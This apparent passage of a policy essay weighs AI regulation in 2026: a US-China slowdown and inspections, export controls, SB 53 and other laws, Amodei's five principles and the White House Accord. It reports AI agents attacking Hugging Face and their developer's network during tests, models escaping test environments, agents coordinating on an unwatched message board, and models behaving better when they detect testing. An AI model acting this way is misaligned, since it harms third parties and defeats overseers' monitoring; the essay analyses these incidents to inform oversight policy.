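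An inspector who found one of the banned missiles had found a violation, but having a data centre isn't a violation. Although big data centres are hard to hide, a company can hide the purpose of the calculations it runs in them. To discover that purpose, inspectors would need records, code and perhaps the model itself, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. A government would also have to worry that a foreign inspector was a spy.

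Goldstein draws four difficulties from the June post:

- The world took decades to build the institutions and trust behind earlier arms control, and Anthropic thinks that AI leaves much less time.
- Training is easy to conceal, its inputs have many other uses, and a developer that cheats could take the lead.
- The checks would have to cover developers all over the world, so that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.
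- Chip designers and manufacturers would have to cooperate. If AI takes over AI research, the speed of progress will depend on how much computing power is available.

Automated AI research could help inspectors in one way. Today a skilled team can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas. If ideas also came from AI systems, which need chips to run, a limit on computing power would restrain research more directly.

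Goldstein adds China as a fifth difficulty and notes that Anthropic's analysis of how to manage the transition never mentions the country by name. He thinks a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing.

The missile treaty lasted more than 30 years before it collapsed in 2019, after years in which each side accused the other of violations. Tham draws a pessimistic lesson from the collapse, but an AI agreement could end much sooner and still allow the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for. However, it would need inspections that worked almost from the start.

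The hardest part of an agreement would probably be checking how companies use AI in research. METR's estimates of how much AI sped up research at Anthropic varied so much with the method that parties to a treaty limiting the speed-up would keep arguing over how to measure it. A simple rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, would be easier to check.

Embedded evaluators could work reasonably well among American companies that all trust METR. It is much harder to imagine DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, giving six American evaluators free access to its offices, or Anthropic doing the same for six evaluators from Beijing.

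Clark suggested a less intrusive approach in Bangkok. According to 葛 (2026), *“AI宛如高速夜行、没有刹车的F1赛车”，IMF年会聚焦AI狂飙*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, he proposed that developers test a model once and that several countries recognise the result. The idea came from his remark about toys. Manufacturers label and test plastic toys for poisons, and countries have arrangements for accepting one another's tests.

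This would save companies from repeating the same test in every market, and governments would only need to agree on what a good test is. But it would not verify a slowdown. Toys are tested after they are finished, whereas much of the danger from AI arises while companies are still training a model or using it in-house.

### Is China really in favour of regulation?

In Bangkok, Clark contrasted Trump, who opposed regulating AI, with China, which did not. China's public statements support Clark's view. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping urging AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. A month later, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,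 governance* (2026).

China also has binding rules at home. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. So Clark is right that Beijing doesn't object to regulating AI.

China's 2023 measures differ from the rules Clark is asking for. They deal largely with what AI services tell the public, including on politics, and they exempt research and development that doesn't reach the public. If a Chinese company had run OpenAI's July tests, with an unreleased model and no customers, the measures would not have applied. Tham wrote in June that China lacked even the voluntary American arrangement, which gives officials and their partners 30 days to evaluate a frontier model before its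 launch. This is a little unfair, since China does require assessments, but a model that is careful about politics can still be very good at hacking.

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that before talks the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. The post is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than a minister's statement would be, because an account like this can float a position that the government may later drop.

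Even so, Clark wants American law to require disclosure. Such a law would make talks easier if China means what the post said, and it would remove an excuse for delay if the condition is only an excuse. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. That may be true, but it would not make the safeguards any less useful.

Anthropic is poorly placed to make this case in China. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, anywhere in the world. In Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expects AI to match his own programming skills within a year, but he keeps working on it because other companies would anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race,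 too", he writes. One researcher's blog doesn't show what Beijing will do, but the American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would recognize his reasoning.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

The United States and China made their clearest commitments in written statements after Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council said "in November". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

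The two accounts differ only slightly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries will speed up work on military crisis communications. Amodei, who is often critical of China, applauded the incident channel.

If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident and not an attack. But Washington can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI was slow to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, and after a similar break-in, China would probably notice the intrusion before anyone in Washington could explain it. The passages that describe the channel also don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

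The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen are much vaguer. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not exactly what it means.

The most specific claim is an oral one from Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

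A rule that a person must be "involved" in decisions to use weapons can require very little. An officer who approves a thousand targets in 24 hours, with less than a minute and a half for each, would satisfy it. Even a strict version would apply only to weapons, so companies could still train models as fast as they like.

So far, the two countries have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong. They have not agreed on a common test or a limit on training, and their written commitments don't allow either side to inspect the other.

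### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China. Hsiao also reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

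Trump and the Chinese media each have a point, but about different slowdowns. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies catch up. If everyone slows down equally, the leading country, which Goldstein thinks is the United States, stays ahead. China would then be promising to remain second, so a fair agreement might have to offer it something in return.

Anthropic shares much of Trump's concern about losing the lead. Clark (2025) told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning without safety was not enough. In May 2026 the company warned that letting China catch up could lead to AI-powered mass surveillance and make AI safety harder to monitor, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing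 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei's proposed solution is to keep advanced chips from China. If export controls slow Chinese developers, American companies can slow down too without losing their lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China catch up.

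Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American companies are six months ahead and slow to half their normal pace. If Chinese companies continue at full pace, they gain half a month every month and catch up after 12 months. If a shortage of chips holds them to three-quarters of full pace, they gain a quarter of a month every month and catch up after 24 months. If the controls held them to half pace, they would not catch up. In general, a lead of L months lasts for L / (c − u) months, where c is the Chinese pace, u is the American pace, and c is greater than u.

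This is a reasonable reply to Trump, but it treats the two speeds as independent. Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Amodei complained in July that this makes export controls less effective (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of carrying out the largest distillation attack it knows of.

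Distillation helps a company catch up with the model it copies, but it helps much less in overtaking that model. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on copying, slower progress by the leading American companies would slow them too. Trump's argument is strongest if Chinese companies can advance without American help.

Export controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Tham notes that Beijing responded to them by subsidising a domestic chip industry led by Huawei and supporting DeepSeek's efficient models. If China made its own chips, it would be less vulnerable to American pressure, and foreign inspectors would find it harder to count them.

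The controls also make negotiations harder. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. That is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who already see a slowdown as a way to contain China.

Amodei wants to seek coordination with China without relaxing export controls. The controls give American companies more time to slow down even if China doesn't, but they also leave China with less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. Washington could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. That might make an agreement attractive to Beijing, but it would also reduce the lead Amodei is counting on.

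## What would robust regulation add to existing law?

In Bangkok, Clark called it "remarkable" that the toys he buys for his children are regulated more than the AI he works on, according to Deccan Chronicle. The claim is easy to check because American toy law sets out a few definite steps.

### A toy train and a frontier model

Suppose a company wants to sell a painted wooden train for two-year-olds in the United States. In 2008 Congress made the industry's own toy standard, ASTM F963, compulsory. Under that standard the train can't shed parts small enough to choke a child, and a separate federal rule limits lead in its paint to 90 parts per million. The company has to send samples to a laboratory that the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted for those tests. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate that lists each rule the train meets and names the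 laboratory. It also marks the trains so people can trace a batch. It has to retest from time to time and whenever it changes the paint.

If the company later learns that the train may have a dangerous defect, it has 24 hours to tell the CPSC. Companies usually agree to a recall, but the agency can order one after a hearing. It can also seek fines of up to $120,000 per violation and about $17 million for a related series of violations.

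When Anthropic finishes a new frontier model, there is no federal safety standard that a laboratory could test it against or that Anthropic could certify it meets. The company can let government testers examine the model before release, but it doesn't have to. California law requires it to publish some documents by the day of release, and then it can start selling access. No federal agency has a recall power designed for AI models.

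Clark is right that a toy has to pass more steps, but toy law is less strict than his remark suggests. The CPSC doesn't approve the train before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer pays the laboratory. The system works mainly because the standard is precise. Any competent laboratory will find about the same amount of lead in the paint, and testing doesn't change that amount. Evaluators of frontier models have no agreed measurements like this, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

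The comparison with toys is most misleading about timing. A toy train in a warehouse is harmless, so the law need not apply until just before the sale. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a law covering only products on sale would not have prevented. Recalls can be much easier for AI, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, while recalled toys may stay in cupboards for years.

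### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act already deal specifically with the most capable models. Their computing thresholds are based on the number of basic calculations used to train a model, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion calculations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
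|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | The same group | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data (most safety documents go to regulators) |
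| Must report | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can anyone block a release? | No | No | No approval needed beforehand, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

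Under SB 53, the company must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must follow that framework. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it can't punish employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

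SB 53 already comes close to what Clark asked for in his interview with the IMF's magazine, where he said companies should have to disclose how they secure and test their models. A federal version would cover the whole country and might require more detail. It would change fairly little for Anthropic, which SB 53 already covers.

The July attack also showed a gap in this kind of law. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack triggered no duty to disclose, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The EU's law would probably not have helped much either, because it largely exempts research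 and testing before a model goes on the market.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover agents that break into their own developer's network, as OpenAI's did a few days later. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger internal security rules.

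In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill that would have applied to training as well as release and required outside audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, calls SB 53's failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill originally forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final negotiations removed that ban.

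California has begun to add to existing law. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. That same month, the state adopted what his office describes as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

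The American fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. In August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. If postponing a launch by one day reduced that day's revenue by 1%, the company would lose almost $1.8 million, more than the maximum penalty. The EU's maximum fine at that revenue would be nearly $2 billion. A toymaker can be fined more for a series of related violations than a frontier developer can for a single violation of SB 53.

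### Did OpenAI break the California law?

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three, with different precautions at each tier. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

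OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that July's attack had made most urgent.

On these facts, the Midas Project has the better argument. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, and following a different one doesn't obviously meet that requirement. OpenAI might still find a defence in the exact wording, but its statement to Forlini doesn't explain the missing tiers.

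OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also appears to serve both California and EU law. It uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four risk categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) match those in the EU's code of practice for models that pose such risk. Using one document for both laws saves paperwork, and it lets California enforce promises that OpenAI may have written mainly for the EU.

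A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required for high hacking risk. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Fortune, 2026).

Both disputes arise because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since the attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than one whose meaning is open to dispute. A common minimum standard would remove much of that incentive, because companies could not lower its requirements by rewording their frameworks.

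In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the July attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and removed protections during tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

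The suit shows that ordinary law can reach frontier companies. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53 doesn't allow any official to do. But a lawsuit only addresses conduct that has already happened, and it is a poor way to write technical rules because the court deals with one company's conduct and its rivals can only guess how the decision applies to them.

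### Amodei's June proposal

Clark said in Bangkok that he would start with disclosure, but four months earlier Amodei, his chief executive at Anthropic, had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and that a detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June, he thought, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the dangers were real.

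He wanted American law to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. An outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

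The testers could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. To limit abuse of the blocking power, Amodei would confine it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. For example, a president could not lawfully block a model because its chatbot's answers insulted him.

This would add far more to existing law than Clark's disclosure rule. Amodei would stop there for now because rules written before a danger takes shape may miss it, but by the time people understand a technology, it can be hard to control (the Collingridge dilemma). He thinks governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

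The June proposal would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face a month later. It would have let the government block the deployment of models, but the model mainly responsible for the attack had not been released.

### The five principles

In his November essay, Amodei extended the proposal to what companies do with models internally. He listed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The principles are an outline and still lack most of the details that would determine how well they work.

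**Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, but could send sensitive details to evaluators or regulators instead of publishing them. A law could require the company to file an assessment signed by a senior executive before starting a training run, with penalties for false statements. Inspectors could easily compare the filing date with the company's records of the run.

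Judging the assessment itself is harder, because the model doesn't exist when training starts and the company has to extrapolate from earlier ones. The outline also leaves "serious incident" undefined. A definition in SB 53 excluded the July attack, so legislators could repeat the mistake by copying that definition.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as releases. Stanton quotes Amodei's request for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. That could mean written reasons, a deadline and a right to appeal to a court. In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A statute could specify in advance when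 officials may intervene and what they must prove.

The outline doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable or how officials would keep the tests safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, and this principle would make that kind of test compulsory. A law that requires more such tests should also require secure test environments and constant monitoring. Otherwise, the tests could cause some of the incidents the law is meant to prevent.

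**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as Anthropic already does for METR. The law would give evaluators the authority that METR lacks. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Refusing an evaluator access to a project could itself become a violation, and a company could no longer end the arrangement after an awkward report. Somebody would still have to choose the evaluators, pay them and decide what they may publish.

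**Regulation could limit the speed of self-improvement.** After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage suggesting an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. With a new model every four months, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by up to half and a 90-day wait by up to three-quarters.

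This is probably the easiest principle to enforce. The company could block its capability researchers' accounts from the new model until the wait ends, and an evaluator could check the access logs. Parekh notes that Anthropic's version still lets people use the new model for safety and security work. That exception is sensible, but its boundary is unclear, since a tool that finds errors in safety software will also find them in training software.

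Companies would also have an incentive to avoid the trigger. Suppose the law defines "significantly greater" as five points on an index of capabilities, and a company trains three models, each four points better than the last. None triggers a wait, although together they gain 12 points. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed its waiting period. The second model would then trigger a wait, because it is eight points better than that one. Legislators would also have to specify when the waiting period starts. If it starts only when training officially ends, a company could use an unfinished version internally before then. Starting the period at the first internal use would prevent this.

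*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) expected companies to be strongly motivated to automate their workflows once agents could do months of engineering work unaided. A waiting period would matter most then, but companies would also be most tempted to get around it.

**Pacing the frontier.** Laws would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the thresholds, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), because they reward companies for making models safer.

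A limit on computing would be simpler to enforce than a capability threshold. An inspector can count calculations during a training run, but a capability shows up only when somebody tests the model, which may be after it has crossed the threshold. Regular tests of partly trained versions would help. A law would still need to specify which safety measures "match" a given level of capability, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two.

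Parekh points out that the testing and pacing principles together come close to a "license to train". An agency could stop a company from training a model even if there was no immediate danger. No law in the table gives an American official that power. That power is the largest addition in the outline and the one with the most unanswered questions. Amodei refers to a "qualified agency" but doesn't say which one.

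In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation. This would partly make up for weak rules, since a company could pass an outdated test and still have to pay its victims. But liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for damage much greater than its own value. Beyond that point, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't grow with the potential damage.

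### Are the tests ready?

The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in a similar plan from OpenAI depend on things that don't exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. Building them would take years. The same is largely true of Amodei's testing and pacing principles.

A safety test can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. It would stop four of the five dangerous models and nine or ten of the 95 safe ones, so about 70% of the blocked models would be safe. The test would still be useful because it stops most of the dangerous models, but its errors suggest that a failed test should lead to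 a temporary hold and closer examination, not an automatic ban.

Companies could also game the tests. If private evaluators compete for their business, companies may choose the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Toymakers also pay the laboratories that test their products, but anyone can repeat a test for lead. The FAA is a less reassuring model than Amodei suggests, because it had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people. An agency would reduce this problem if it assigned evaluators to companies and occasionally repeated their tests.

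These objections apply to some of the five principles more than others. Companies can file risk assessments, report incidents, give evaluators access and observe a waiting period without any scientific breakthrough, but blocking a model because of a test score requires much better tests. A sensible law could introduce the easier duties immediately and let an agency set thresholds as the evidence improves. In the meantime, the agency could have a temporary power to stop a model that is clearly dangerous.

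### Smaller companies and open-weight models

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If obeying a law costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of a company's revenue if it brings in $500 million, and less than 0.02% if it brings in $65 billion. Toy law eases this burden by excusing small-batch manufacturers from certain outside tests, though not those for lead paint or small parts. SB 53 also gives smaller developers lighter duties. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic had favoured exemptions based on revenue or training spending, or rules that covered only the most advanced models.

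SB 53 exempts companies from its main duties based on revenue, so a start-up could train a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors and be exempt because it had not yet sold anything. Spending on training is a better guide than revenue to what a model can do, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. A threshold based on tested capability would be the most accurate, but every company near the threshold would have to pay for tests.

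Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Testing before release is therefore more important than for a model that stays on a company's own servers. But a power to block releases, if strict enough to be useful, could prevent the most capable open models from being released at all. Amodei told critics that he wanted rules that allowed such models while addressing their particular risks, but he didn't explain how.

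American law also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. It could forbid American cloud companies to host them, but that would inconvenience ordinary customers more than determined criminals. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If that holds for hacking, blocking an American model might keep its abilities out of public hands for only that long. The delay would be useful because software companies could use it to fix weaknesses, but regulators could not rely on it as a permanent solution.

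### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI czar, says that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI". Departments of motor vehicles are the state offices that license drivers and register cars, and Americans associate them with long queues. Kahn reports that Sacks expects similar waits for models to be tested and approved. Sacks thinks this would handicap the United States against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. He also fears that power over AI would become too concentrated.

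Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety rules. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Large restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but Kahn thinks the public is clearly better off with food safety laws. He makes a similar point about cars. On China, he notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

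These examples show that regulation doesn't have to destroy an industry, but they are weaker evidence about delay. A restaurant inspector doesn't have to approve each new dish, and American carmakers certify their own models, which the federal regulator tests only after they are on sale. Aircraft and new drugs do need government approval first, so they are closer comparisons for Amodei's proposed blocking power. In his June essay, Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. He wants regulators to move faster on drugs and be stricter about AI, arguing that AI's dangers are new and appear very quickly. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI agency would be quick.

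The queue could still be short, because there are few frontier companies. If five of them each released a model every four months, an agency would have 15 models a year to review. At 30 days per model, that would be 450 days of work for one team, so two teams could keep up on average, and a third would help when several companies released models at once. Reviewing internal models and training runs would add to the load. The agency would also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Congress could limit the delay by letting a model go ahead after a set deadline unless the agency gives written reasons to hold it, though an understaffed agency might then let dangerous models through by default.

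A larger budget would do less to address Sacks's worry about concentrated power. An official who can stop a training run could favour one company over another or demand something in return for approval. A law could make this harder by limiting the grounds for a block to a few specific dangers, requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal. Without such a law, though, a few company executives decide whether to stop a training run, and they don't have to give reasons or hear an appeal.

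## Why has Washington relied on voluntary promises?

Shortly before Clark argued in Bangkok for mandatory disclosure, the federal government settled for weaker, voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, a single page of promises about how the companies will supervise their own frontier models. Senators discussed bills that month that would have bound the companies by law, but passed none.

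### What the companies signed

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each company promises four layers of control:

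1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

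*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord leaves open whether it will eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

This goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because the promise about hacking applies during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped test environments. A company that had made this promise in June would plainly have broken it if its agents had then attacked Hugging Face.

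The wording of the audits is much weaker. Both the internal team and the outside auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. In July OpenAI was monitoring much of its work but not the hacking tests. An auditor who checked only whether the monitors were working as OpenAI intended could have passed them while 1,200 agents were using a message board that nobody was watching.

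The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. It doesn't mention AI systems doing AI research, which Clark and Amodei give as a main reason for slowing down. The companies also made no promise about the pace of development.

None of the four layers has a deadline, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the accord by waiting until 2028 to appoint its auditor. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, that they needn't publish the findings, and that the text mentions no consequences for falling short. The auditor also has no power to stop a release.

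A board committee could stop one, because directors can overrule managers. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases, but it did not prevent the July attack. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to restrain him.

### Enron had four layers too

The accord, which Trump told reporters was "almost like a constitution", more closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal financial controls, an internal audit team, an outside accounting firm and a board audit committee. The energy company Enron had all of these when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in the previous year and $27 million from selling it other services.

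Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Chief executives must now certify their company's accounts, and one who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The audit committee, not management, hires the outside auditor. The act also limits the other services an auditor may sell to a client it audits, and it created a board that inspects auditors.

The accord has the structure Enron had, without the legal duties Congress added afterwards. Even in 2001, accountants also had detailed rules for correct accounts, while AI evaluators have no agreed standard for an aligned model.

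Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which may slightly understate its force. Federal and state law prohibit companies from deceiving their customers, so a company that advertises four layers of control but has only two could face a lawsuit. California is already suing OpenAI, partly on the grounds that it misled the public about its safeguards. But it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise as vague as "robust internal controls".

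### The administration's case

The administration presents the accord as a choice, not a stopgap until Congress acts. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

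Part of the argument for voluntary promises is about growth. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution and vowed not to "stifle" it. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" and asked Congress to write the name into law. He also repeated his support for building data centres quickly, though many nearby communities object.

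Competition with China is the other reason. Trump had already called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and Sacks objects that a system of approvals would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. This is a serious argument against long waits for approval, but a much weaker one against the duties in the accord, because an outside audit or a board committee takes little time away from training. The administration evidently agrees, since it asked the companies to adopt both. It rejects making them compulsory, though a compulsory audit need not take longer than a voluntary one.

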